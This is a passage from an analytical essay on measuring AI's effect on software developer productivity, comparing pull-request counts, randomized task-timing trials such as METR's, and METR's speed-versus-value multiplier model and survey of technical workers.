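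This changes what the company's multiplier means. If only pull requests reviewed by a person count as output, the multiplier falls from 2.09x to about 1.6x (2.09 × 0.68 / 0.89). If only pull requests on which a person wrote a comment count, the same calculation gives roughly 1.1x. Neither is a better measure of productivity, since a good change may need no comment and an AI reviewer may catch faults that a tired colleague would miss. But the company's measure counted a merge in 2026 the same as one in early 2025, when a person had nearly always looked at the change first.

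Merging a pull request never proved that a reviewer had read it closely. Even before the target, most pull requests at the company were merged without a written comment from a reviewer. Now nearly a third are merged without any human reviewer, so the count depends much more on how good the author's judgment and the automated checks are.

He and colleagues conclude only that the company has seen no sudden drop in quality so far. Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Authors were also no more likely to follow AI-written changes with fixes than with new features. But reverts are a crude measure, because engineers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Some problems, such as code that nobody understands, also take longer to appear than the study lasted.

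Waiting times did increase for some changes. Pull requests labeled as AI-generated took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests of similar size by the same authors. Among merged changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, up from about 63 before the volume rose.

AI tools also became a noticeable expense. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 a month per active developer. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7 over the same months, so tool spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. These figures omit engineers' time and the cost of Cursor, the company's other AI tool. The expense is still small relative to salaries. If an engineer costs $20,000 a month, as in the earlier example,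 adding $856 reduces a multiplier of 2.09x per developer to about 2.0x per dollar. The reduction would be larger if spending kept rising this quickly.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off every customer's access to the model until July 1. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption as a natural experiment, because the government, rather than the developers, chose the dates.

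Hua found 297 developers on GitHub who had used Fable 5 in its first three days. While Fable 5 was suspended, most of their work with Claude moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test in which models fix problems in existing programs. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. If the benchmark measures something that matters in ordinary work, losing the better model should have made the first group less productive.

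The outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. This merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), but the difference was not statistically significant.

One reading is that the stronger model did not help much. Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents jobs that the older model could already do, so the harder benchmark problems that Fable 5 solves rarely come up. Consistent with this, the paper also reports that after five other upgrades to Claude in 2026, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2) and pull requests failed their automated tests about as often as before. He and colleagues found no significant extra gain for AI users over non-users after any of three model releases, although few non-users were left and the method would miss improvements that reached both groups.

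The other reading is that Fable 5 helped in ways Hua's unit could not measure, which is more convincing for the merge rate. Before the model came out, its future users were already getting about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week, so even a rise to 100% would have multiplied the rate by only 1.08. The rate also doesn't capture volume, because it is divided by the number of pull requests opened. A developer who opened and merged twice as many would have doubled their output with no change in the rate.

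Most of the pull requests also lacked the independent acceptance that was supposed to make them a meaningful unit. Hua checked 2,019 of them and found that authors had merged 95% themselves and 90% had no approval from any other account. Half of the merges in each period happened within half an hour of the proposal. On these projects, a merge shows that the author was satisfied, and an author can be equally satisfied with work from either model. Hua acknowledges that the estimates are too small if the models' differences show up mainly when someone else reviews the code.

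The number of pull requests merged per week has no such ceiling, so it is a better test. Over six upgrades, developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4% more per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This is fair evidence against a large immediate jump in the count, but it covers only the first week with each new model. The count also wouldn't change if a developer finished the same number of changes in half the time or took on bigger ones. Hua had no reliable comparison group for weekly counts during the suspension, but Fable 5's users opened about as many pull requests per day then (5.0) as before its release (4.8) and after its return (5.2).

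Hua's result also doesn't conflict with the 1.46x or the 24% above, because those studies compare using a tool with not using it, while Hua compares one strong model with another. AI could have doubled these developers' output before June 2026, and Hua would still have found almost no change from the suspension.

### Figures from Honeycomb and Anthropic

Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, had the opposite experience with a model upgrade. In August 2025 its founders asked every employee to try to double their productivity within a year. According to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, the increase came in February 2026 with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. The number of engineers using Claude Code barely changed between January and March, but each ran 3.3 times as many sessions because they had stopped supervising every step. Honeycomb had also reorganized in January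 and moved people toward new projects, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

The title's jump from 30 to 70 (74 at its highest), or about 2.5x, counts merges across the whole company on its busiest weekday, and the company had also hired more people. The median engineer's output rose by about 45% from a later baseline, its level before February 2026. Engineers near the top of the distribution gained more, and those near the bottom gained little. The headline multiplier doesn't describe a typical engineer, and neither does Anthropic's average of lines per engineer.

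Honeycomb also published numbers that show how much AI replaced other work. Before February, its engineers merged about 120 pull requests a week with no sign of AI involvement. By April, this had fallen to between 60 and 80, while pull requests marked as AI's had grown from almost none to between 150 and 200. Counting only AI's pull requests would suggest a gain of up to 200 a week, but the net gain was between 90 and 160. In the second quarter of 2026, incidents, the failures that on-call teams have to respond to, reached 2.9 times their 2024 level. Honeycomb attributes this to the volume of change and reports no spectacular failures caused by AI.

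Anthropic reports a 67% increase in merged pull requests per engineer, which is smaller than the increases it reports in lines of code. O'Reilly describes the 67% as a daily rate, measured while the engineering organization and its use of Claude were both growing. If it covers roughly the same months as the 2.5x rise in lines per engineer, the average pull request grew by about half (2.5 ÷ 1.67 ≈ 1.5), and a company could report a larger gain by counting lines instead of pull requests.

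### Per engineer or per hour of coding

The size of the measured gain depends on the denominator. Developers are producing 5% to 15% more pull requests with AI, but about 40% more per hour spent coding. These figures appear to come from DX's *AI productivity gains*, the transcript of a conversation at a DX conference. In it, Brian Houck of Microsoft, a co-author of the SPACE framework, presented both as findings from his own research but didn't name a study.

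DX's own results, from the same conversation, cover more than 400 companies and resemble the lower figure. LeadDev's *AI productivity gains are closer to 10% than 10x* (2026) reports that the median company's pull requests per engineer rose by 7.76% between November 2024 and February 2026. Even at the 90th percentile, the gain was about 44%. AI use rose by an average of 65% over the period, but many developers were already using it at the start. The 7.76% therefore reflects increased AI use and whatever else changed at those companies, and is probably smaller than the gain over using no AI at all.

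Houck's two figures can both be true if developers spend less time coding. If pull requests rose 10% overall and 40% per coding hour, coding time must have fallen by about 21% (1.10 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.79). DX's chief executive, Abi Noda, cited an earlier study by Houck in which developers spent only about 14% of their time coding. That is 5.6 hours of a 40-hour week, so a 21% reduction would save 1.2 hours. The multiplier is 1.4x per hour of coding but 1.1x per hour of work, and an employer pays for all 40 hours. Neither Houck nor Noda knew where the saved time went, though Noda suggested that some of it was spent checking AI's work and waiting for agents to finish.

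The closest published match for the 40% is in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026), which also comes from Microsoft, though neither source mentions the other. The study followed 16,223 engineers for 43 weeks in 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks of heavy Copilot use than in weeks without it, with coding time and web browser time held equal.

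Holding coding time equal is different from dividing pull requests by it. Heilman and colleagues first tried pull requests per coding hour but rejected it because it assumes that twice the hours bring twice the pull requests. At Microsoft, an additional hour of coding was associated with only 2.2% more pull requests, presumably because much of the work happens away from the editor. By that estimate, an engineer who cut coding from 5.6 hours a week to 4.4, without any new tool, would complete about 2% or 3% fewer pull requests, but output per coding hour would rise by about 24%. A large part of a 40% gain per hour could therefore come from coding less.

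Heilman and colleagues also tested whether engineers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Splitting would have increased small pull requests the most, but the largest increase, 70%, was in those that touched seven or more files. Use of Microsoft's other AI assistants, such as those in Word and Outlook, did not predict more pull requests, so the pattern isn't just due to energetic weeks in which people use more AI of every kind. The study still can't rule out that engineers used Copilot in weeks when their tasks suited it. Such tasks may be quick to finish even without Copilot, in which case the 40.5% overstates its effect.

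The coding hour is becoming harder to interpret. Heilman and colleagues measured it as time active in a code editor, which made sense when people used Copilot mainly there. An engineer might now assign a task to an agent, go to a meeting, and merge the result an hour later with almost no coding time recorded. Pull requests per coding hour could then rise to almost any level, even if the task took as long as before from start to finish.

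## Controlled experiments counted in hours per task

A controlled experiment can fix the work and count the hours it takes, instead of counting how much people produce. Researchers choose one or more tasks, randomly decide whether people may use AI, and compare the times. The unit of output is one completed task, and the speed multiplier is the time the tasks take without AI divided by the time they take with it. If a task averages two hours without AI and one hour with it, the multiplier is 2x.

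Random assignment matters because people who decide for themselves when to use AI may pick the work that suits it, as Heilman and colleagues' engineers may have done. With enough randomly assigned tasks, the ones done with AI and the ones done without it should be about equally hard, so AI is the best explanation for a large difference in hours. Cui and colleagues also assigned Copilot at random, but they counted pull requests, which a developer can make larger or smaller more easily than a task that existed before the assignment.

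Measuring hours per task still requires someone to choose the tasks. When researchers set one task for everyone, the times are directly comparable, but the result describes only that task. When developers bring their own tasks, the work is real, but each task is timed only once, either with AI or without it, so the researchers have to compare different tasks.

### One task for everyone

The best-known early trial took place in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool running on OpenAI's Codex model. The clock started when a participant received the starter files and stopped at the first version that passed twelve automated tests. Participants with Copilot took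 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it.

The toy server only had to read a request as text and return the right reply, without handling any network traffic, and Codex's training data probably included many similar programs. Participants could see the twelve tests, and their pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, so they had no reason to do more than pass. Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code.

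The averages also leave out the people who didn't finish, which was 10 of the 45 with Copilot and 15 of the 50 without. If most of them were slow, the group without Copilot lost more of its slow members, and the true gain was larger than 55.8%. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but it can't ensure that the people who finish are comparable too.

Google's researchers wanted a task closer to work at a large company. In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues gave 96 Google engineers an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, and asked them to add a service that recorded messages from an imaginary product in Google's own storage system. Half of the engineers could use three internal AI features: code completion, a paste command that adapted copied code to its new surroundings, and a tool that edited code according to a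 written instruction. None of these was an agent that could do the task alone.

Engineers with the AI features averaged 96 minutes, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others averaged. After adjusting for seniority and working habits, Paradis and colleagues estimated the reduction at about 21%, but the 95% interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more.

The interval is so wide because engineers' times on the same task varied greatly, from 4 minutes to 271. Those who normally coded for five or more hours a day took about 32% less time than those who coded less, a bigger difference than the one for AI. By chance, 44% of the AI group were heavy coders, compared with 28% of the other group. Such an imbalance is not surprising when random assignment puts only 48 people in each group.

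### Sixteen developers and their own projects

METR's early-2025 trial, in which developers added many more lines of code with AI, tested them on real work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years.

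Each developer listed repairs and features they wanted to contribute, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether AI was allowed for each task. When it was, developers could use any tool they liked or none, and most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their hours, including time spent on corrections after another developer reviewed the work. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

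Because the tasks were listed before random assignment, developers could not inflate the count by splitting an AI task into several. Becker and colleagues criticize earlier field experiments for allowing this. Developers could still do more within a task than they had planned. One said that some tedious extra changes were worth making with AI but might not have been without it.

The tasks differed in difficulty, so Becker and colleagues used the forecasts to adjust for it:

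log(hours taken) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast hours without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed it and 0 if it didn't. Because the equation uses logarithms, e^b − 1 is the percentage change in time when AI is allowed. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but developers had forecast before the coin flip that those tasks would take somewhat longer. Adjusted for those forecasts, the increase due to AI was 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them time, and believed afterwards that it had.

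The slowdown held up under several checks. On tasks with usable screen recordings, it was 25% by recorded time and 24% by reported time. Developers failed to finish a similar number of tasks without AI (seven) and with it (six), and the slowdown among developers who finished all their tasks was 21%.

The developers' familiarity with their code partly explains the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The slowdown was larger on kinds of work they had done often. A developer using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) for the first time thought AI had saved three hours. Becker and colleagues cautioned that their result might not apply to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

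In Peng and colleagues' trial, a completed task is a toy program that passes twelve tests, while in this one it is a change that the maintainers of a million-line project will accept. "Completed task" is therefore no more uniform a unit than "merged pull request", and both results could be right even if the AI tools had been identical.

### The repeat and its minus signs

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wide use. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. The trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9%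 more. New developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR writes these results as −18% and −4%, and the earlier one as +19%, because it reports the change in time:

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative number therefore means that people got faster. The convention is sensible but easy to misread, especially when METR describes the new result as "a speedup of -18%". The original group's estimate moved from 19% slower to 18% faster in the follow-up, but Michels and colleagues called it "essentially unchanged" in their review, perhaps because they overlooked the minus sign.

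Percentages of time also don't convert directly into multipliers. Someone who takes 50% less time works at 2x, not 1.5x. The multiplier is 1 ÷ (1 + change in time), so Peng and colleagues' "55.8% faster", which means 55.8% less time, is about 2.3x, although many readers would take it for 1.56x.

| Trial | AI tools | Change in time | 95% interval | Speed multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | GitHub Copilot | −56% | −89% to −21% | 2.3x |
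| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | three Google features | −21% | −40% to +3% | 1.3x |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 | mostly Cursor with Claude | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| METR, from August 2025, returning developers | newer tools, including agents | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.2x |
| METR, from August 2025, new developers | newer tools, including agents | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

METR thinks developers were getting more of a speedup in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this on conversations with participants rather than on the change from 0.84x to 1.2x in the METR rows. It calls the new data only very weak evidence of the size of the change. The commentary *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) criticizes posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost, when METR's main message was that the experiment had stopped working.

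### How the task gave way as a unit

The experiment depended on developers letting a coin flip decide whether they could use AI on each task, and by late 2025 many no longer would. Some declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

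Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take two hours each with or without AI, and the other five take 20 hours each by hand but two with AI. All ten would take 110 hours without AI and 20 with it, a speed multiplier of 5.5x. If the developer submits only the first five, even a perfectly run experiment would measure a multiplier of 1x, because randomly assigning submitted tasks to be done with or without AI doesn't affect which tasks are submitted.

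The example also shows that the multiplier depends on how the tasks are averaged. METR's equation works with proportional changes and gives each task the same weight, regardless of length. Applied to all ten tasks, it would give about 3.2x instead of 5.5x, because half of the tasks have a multiplier of 1x and half have 10x, and the equation takes the geometric mean (√(1 × 10) ≈ 3.2). Both figures are correct, but 5.5x is the speedup for the total work, while 3.2x is the speedup for a typical task.

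METR concludes that its estimates probably understate AI's effect on these developers. This is plausible, but it assumes that AI helps most with the tasks that developers held back. The developers expected it to, but those in the early-2025 trial had also expected a gain and were wrong. The bias may also be moderate, since METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, though these probably include the keenest users of AI.

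Lower pay may explain some of the reluctance. METR paid $150 an hour in the early-2025 trial and $50 in the repeat, and fewer people will agree to work without AI at the lower rate. But even after the better-paid trial, one developer had said they probably wouldn't join another, because they didn't want to give up AI for half of their tasks.

METR worried mainly about selection, but unfinished tasks could also bias the results. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Abandoned tasks have no completion time, so if developers mostly abandon the long ones, the average time without AI comes out too short and AI looks less useful than it is. In the early-2025 trial, unfinished tasks had been split almost evenly between those done with and without AI, so this had mattered little.

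A finished task could also mean different things with and without AI. Some developers told METR that the code differed in quality, or that they had added different amounts of documentation or testing. The trial would count a fix with a full set of tests and a fix without one as the same output. Comparing hours would therefore understate AI's effect on productivity if the work done with AI was more thorough, and overstate it if that work was sloppier.

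Agents also made hours harder to measure. While an agent worked on one task, a developer would often turn to something unrelated, and some found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Suppose a developer runs three agents on three tasks, divides attention equally among them, and finishes all three in a three-hour afternoon. By hand, each task would have taken two hours. Each task took three hours from start to finish, which gives a multiplier of 0.67x, but only one hour of the developer's attention, which gives 2x. The afternoon as a whole supports 2x, because six hours of work took three. But a trial that assigns AI task by task needs a time for each task, and if the developer had also spent part of the afternoon on a no-AI task, even the total would be hard to divide.

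### METR's attempts at a replacement

In the same post, METR listed six other ways to study the question, most of which solve one problem but create another. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept random assignment. Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole study would leave developers no reason to hold back particular tasks. But it would deter even more of the people who rely on AI and be less able to detect a difference.

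METR also proposed surveys, tests of agents working alone, and records of ordinary AI use. It had already tried the last approach when Amy Deng analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff, looking for an upper limit on the gains from agents. Such a study doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but the transcripts contain no work done without it, so researchers have to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

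The remaining option was to go back to a fixed task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a research note published on November 30, describes a pilot in which everyone tried to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. Each participant had eight hours of active human time and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

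This design avoids several of the earlier failures. Nobody has to work without AI, so the people who depend on it most have less reason to refuse to take part. Participants can't withhold tasks, because there is only one. They improve the script as much as they can in the time available, so they can't fail to finish. Counting only active human time also gives a rule for periods when an agent is working and the person isn't, though it counts no hours for the agent's unattended work.

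But 1.8x compares one AI model with another and can't be converted into a multiplier over working without AI. It also comes from a pilot on a single task, which is unusual because a program's running time gives clear feedback after every change. Measuring in hours can exaggerate small differences on such a task. If most of the improvement comes early and progress then levels off, a script that is only slightly faster at the halfway point can represent a lead of several hours.

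Hua found little difference in merge rates between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The pilot doesn't contradict this, because it compared Fable 5 with an older model, on a task where any additional skill improved the result.

### Cause without worth

Random assignment provides the best available evidence that AI caused a difference in hours, at least for the people and tasks in the experiment. It doesn't show that the tasks were worth doing. Peng and colleagues' participants produced 70 working versions of a web server that had no use outside the experiment. METR's developers chose changes that they wanted in their projects, which is much better evidence that the work was worth doing, but the study counted a small correction and a feature that users had been waiting for as one task each.

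Timing also stops when the task is complete, and some problems may only appear later. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an online experiment with coding agents, found that people who used an agent did better on the initial task but understood their code less well. When they had to extend that code, they did no better than people without an agent, although they preferred working with one. A trial that ended at the first task would have recorded only the gain. Developers who maintain their own code will also have to extend it, and in a team that work may fall to a colleague who has never seen the code.

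The list of tasks can also go out of date. Some of METR's participants said they had begun using agents to attempt different kinds of work that suited AI. An experiment with a fixed list measures how much faster people complete those tasks, including some they might no longer bother with. It leaves out tasks they would take on only with AI. The tasks that developers withheld from METR are probably the clearest case, since the developers presumably did many of them with AI anyway, outside the experiment.

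## Surveys, and why speed and value give different answers

METR's later experiments had problems partly because AI had changed which tasks developers wanted to do. When that happens, there is more than one correct answer to how much AI speeds someone up, even for one person on one day. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) model this problem for METR in *Formal Uplift*, and METR has used the same ideas in a survey of technical workers.

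The model has three multipliers:

- The old-task multiplier covers the tasks a person did before AI. It divides the time they took then by the time they would take with AI.
- The value multiplier compares what a person's work is worth with and without AI over the same number of hours. The person may choose different tasks in the two cases.
- The new-task multiplier covers the tasks a person does now that AI is available, including any done by hand. It divides the time they would take without AI by the time they take with it.

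The old-task multiplier is usually the lowest and the new-task multiplier the highest. Both measure speed, and they differ only in which tasks they cover.

### One engineer's day

METR illustrates the model with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between writing documents and pull requests. Each takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. If the engineer still splits the day evenly, they finish four documents and eight pull requests.

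old-task multiplier = (4 × 1 + 4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1 + 4 × ½) = 8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33x

new-task multiplier = (4 × 1 + 8 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1 + 8 × ½) = 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5x

The value multiplier also needs a rule for what a day's work is worth. METR uses this one:

value = √(number of documents × number of pull requests)

Under this rule, a day spent entirely on pull requests is worth nothing, and dividing the time evenly is always best. The day's value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a multiplier of 1.41x.

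The gaps widen when AI helps more. In METR's example with a larger speedup, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, while a document takes an hour either way. The engineer used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day, and now finishes four of each.

| Measure | Pull requests 2x as fast | Pull requests 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Old-task multiplier | 1.33x (+33%) | 1.67x (+67%) |
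| Value multiplier | 1.41x (+41%) | 2.24x (+124%) |
| New-task multiplier | 1.5x (+50%) | 3x (+200%) |
| Pull requests per day | 2x | 5x |

The figure in the last row isn't part of METR's example, but most field studies would have reported it. It is higher than all three multipliers because it excludes the half of the day that AI didn't speed up.

The 1.41x depends on the square-root rule, which METR chose for illustration. If each pull request instead needed its own document, and neither was any use alone, the engineer would go from four pairs a day to about 5.3, a value multiplier of 1.33x. If a document and a pull request were worth the same and could replace each other freely, the engineer would stop writing documents and finish 16 pull requests a day instead of four of each, a value multiplier of 2x. AI's effect on each task is the same in all three cases.

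Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for a shortage of another. It is zero for the matched pairs, one for the square-root rule and infinite for the interchangeable items. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) calculated how much output rises at different elasticities when AI makes a task that takes a tenth of someone's working time five times faster. Total output rises by 8.7% if the elasticity is zero, 17.5% if it is one and 40% if it is two. If it is infinite, the person does only the faster task and output rises by 400%.

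Researchers can infer the elasticity from how people divided their time before and after AI, but few studies record both. An engineer who still spends half the day on pull requests after AI makes them twice as fast to complete is behaving as if the elasticity were one.

### The same problem in measuring inflation

Statisticians face this problem when they measure the cost of living. If chicken gets cheaper and beef doesn't, people buy more chicken. Pricing the old shopping basket understates the benefit, because it leaves out what shoppers gain by switching. Pricing the new basket overstates it, because people wouldn't have bought that much chicken at the old price. The economist Konüs showed in 1924 that, under certain conditions, the true change lies between the two estimates.

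In Cunningham and Whitfill's model, an engineer has a budget of eight hours instead of money, and the price of a task is the time it takes. AI cuts the time for the tasks that filled the engineer's day before AI by 25%, from eight hours to six. It cuts the time for the tasks that fill the day with AI by 33%, from twelve hours to eight. The time needed to produce a given amount of value actually falls by about 29%, which corresponds to the 1.41x multiplier.

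The order follows from the options the engineer turned down. With AI, the engineer could have produced 1.33 times as much of everything in the old day, or about 5.3 documents and 5.3 pull requests, in eight hours. The engineer chose a different mix, which must be worth at least as much, so value rose by a factor of at least 1.33. Without AI, the engineer could have spent the eight hours producing everything in the new day divided by 1.5. The engineer chose four documents and four pull requests instead, so the old day must have been worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one, which means value rose by a factor of at most 1.5.

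### When the order fails

This reasoning assumes that people divide their time to get the most value, that they know how much AI helps with each task, and that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

The philosopher Toby Ord criticized the model's assumptions about utility functions, which assign a value to a set of tasks. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, Cunningham and Whitfill acknowledged simplifying but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

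The order of the multipliers can depend on how value is defined. Suppose the square-root rule ranks days correctly but returns diminish, so that doing twice as much of everything makes a day worth only 1.41 times as much. The engineer's value multiplier then drops from 1.41x to 1.19x, which is below the old-task multiplier. But without AI, the engineer would still have needed 1.41 times as many hours to produce a day of equal worth, so a value multiplier that compares hours instead of worth stays at 1.41x, between the other two. *Formal Uplift* covers both definitions and shows that they agree when value grows in proportion to the work.

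The assumption that people judge AI correctly is harder to defend. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI helps most with documents, and so spends six hours on documents and two on pull requests. The day now yields six documents and four pull requests, which would have taken ten hours without AI. The new-task multiplier is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25x, below the old-task multiplier of 1.33x, and the value multiplier is about 1.22x. METR acknowledges that such mistakes can reverse the order of the multipliers.

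People may also have good reasons not to maximize the value of their work today. A developer might use agents for everything for a month to learn what the agents can do, even if some of the work goes more slowly. Employers and employees may value different things, and it is hard to give employees a reason to care about what their employer values.

The model also depends on what counts as one task. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that Anthropic's Claude chatbot could raise productivity across the economy by about 17%. They based this on their findings that people regularly use Claude for tasks that account for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that each use cuts the time by 80%. Their list of tasks came from a US government database of occupations and described work before AI, so by the model's logic 17% should be too low.

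METR thinks the estimate is more likely too high. One entry in the database covers all the translating that a translator does, and people may bring Claude only the passages it handles best. If a fivefold speedup applies only to those passages, the gain for the whole entry could be small. The Windfall Trust disagrees and argues that chatbots can translate and write from start to finish, and that the entries are already narrow enough. The dispute is about how much work counts as one task, much like the earlier question about pull requests.

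### Tasks that only AI made worth doing

The new-task multiplier is most misleading when AI makes a task so much faster that people start doing it for the first time. Cunningham and Whitfill call these "Cadillac tasks". In an earlier draft, Cunningham says the effect of AI is mostly like cutting the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, rather than making every car cheaper. People who would never have paid the old price now drive Cadillacs, but they gain less than the full difference in price.

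Whitfill began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Each app might have taken months by hand and now takes minutes, so the new-task multiplier is very large. But he had written almost no personal software before, even after earlier AI tools reduced the work involved, which suggests that the apps were never worth much compared with the effort.

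In an example from Cunningham, someone spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT do literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. The new-task multiplier for the whole day is about 2x, since the person now gets through almost 16 hours' worth of work in eight. If the person never did those reviews before, the reviews are presumably worth less than eight hours of other work, and since the person does them now, they are presumably worth at least five minutes of it. The value multiplier could therefore be anywhere from about 1x to 2x, and the record of hours isn't enough to determine where in that range it falls.

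The same reasoning applies to the work Anthropic's staff said they would not have done without Claude. The dashboards could plausibly be Cadillac tasks, but people also put off valuable work, such as the 800 error fixes, when it would take too long by hand.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates from staff transcripts that seven people had time savings of about 1.5x to 13x in January 2026. These figures cover only tasks done with Claude Code, so even a new-task multiplier for the whole working day would be lower. For example, someone who spends half the day on tasks that AI makes ten times as fast, and half on tasks it doesn't help with, has a new-task multiplier of 5.5x. METR treats the transcript figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain, and says that people with 10x time savings probably don't create ten times as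 much value.

Cunningham and Whitfill think Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic statistics show only modest growth. This is plausible, but the same gap would appear if workers misjudged their own speed. Surveys that ask about value and speed separately can show whether respondents see any difference between the two.

### METR's survey of technical workers

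Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. The largest group was academics and PhD students (129), followed by software engineers (87), researchers (71), and founders and managers (48). The median respondent reported a speed multiplier of 3x. The median value multiplier ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question's wording.

METR asked about value in three ways because early respondents had disagreed about which question was the most intuitive:

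- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team had to replace you with people who had your skills and knowledge but no AI, how many would it need to hire?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

Answers of two months, two people or one half all correspond to a 2x multiplier. The survey defined value broadly, as whatever "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". For speed, respondents estimated how much AI had changed the time tasks take.

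The wordings can produce different answers even when a respondent makes no mistake. METR expected the question about hiring to produce larger numbers than the question about months, because two people have to coordinate and so may not get twice as much done as one, but the numbers weren't clearly larger. METR also intended the fraction to be roughly the inverse of the number of months, but the answers disagreed noticeably. Diminishing returns could explain some disagreement of this kind, since one question compares worth and the other compares time. Confusion could also explain some of it, and METR admits that people find value harder to think about than speed.

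METR had expected speed to exceed value, as the model predicts, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. In one of its examples, an academic uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the website takes up 10% of the working week and AI doesn't speed up the other 90%, the new-task multiplier is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9x. This side project alone would put the academic above the survey's median for speed. Some respondents may have left such projects out, or thought about their old tasks when they answered.

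One of the value questions also covered other years. The median answer was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and respondents forecast 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure relies on people's memory of their work a year earlier. METR plans to survey the same people again, which would show whether their later answers match their forecasts.

### Who answered, and how consistently

METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. About 70% of respondents were paid, on average $200 each. Half regularly used Claude Code. People who finish a long questionnaire about AI probably think about AI more than their colleagues do, so the medians may not describe technical workers in general.

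METR checked each respondent's answers against one another and gave points for signs of carelessness. A respondent might get points for claiming more experience with agents than with AI tools of any kind, or for giving value estimates that differed by a factor of three. The most common problem was working hours that added up to an impossible total. METR removed ten of the original 359 respondents for having too many points, and about a third had none. Changing the cutoff doesn't affect most of the main results, but it can change the median for speed, because that median is close to the boundary between two answers.

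The value measures were moderately correlated, which is some evidence that people had a stable impression in mind. But the correlations can't show that the impression is right, because someone who overestimates AI's help will probably do so on all three questions.

METR also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median was 29% of salary, which is at least consistent with people believing that AI matters a lot. METR considers this weak evidence. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, and some respondents said they would give up more than their salary. Employees also have little reason to pay for gains that mostly go to their employer. METR would like to repeat the question with a real chance that respondents lose their tools, and to ask employers as well.

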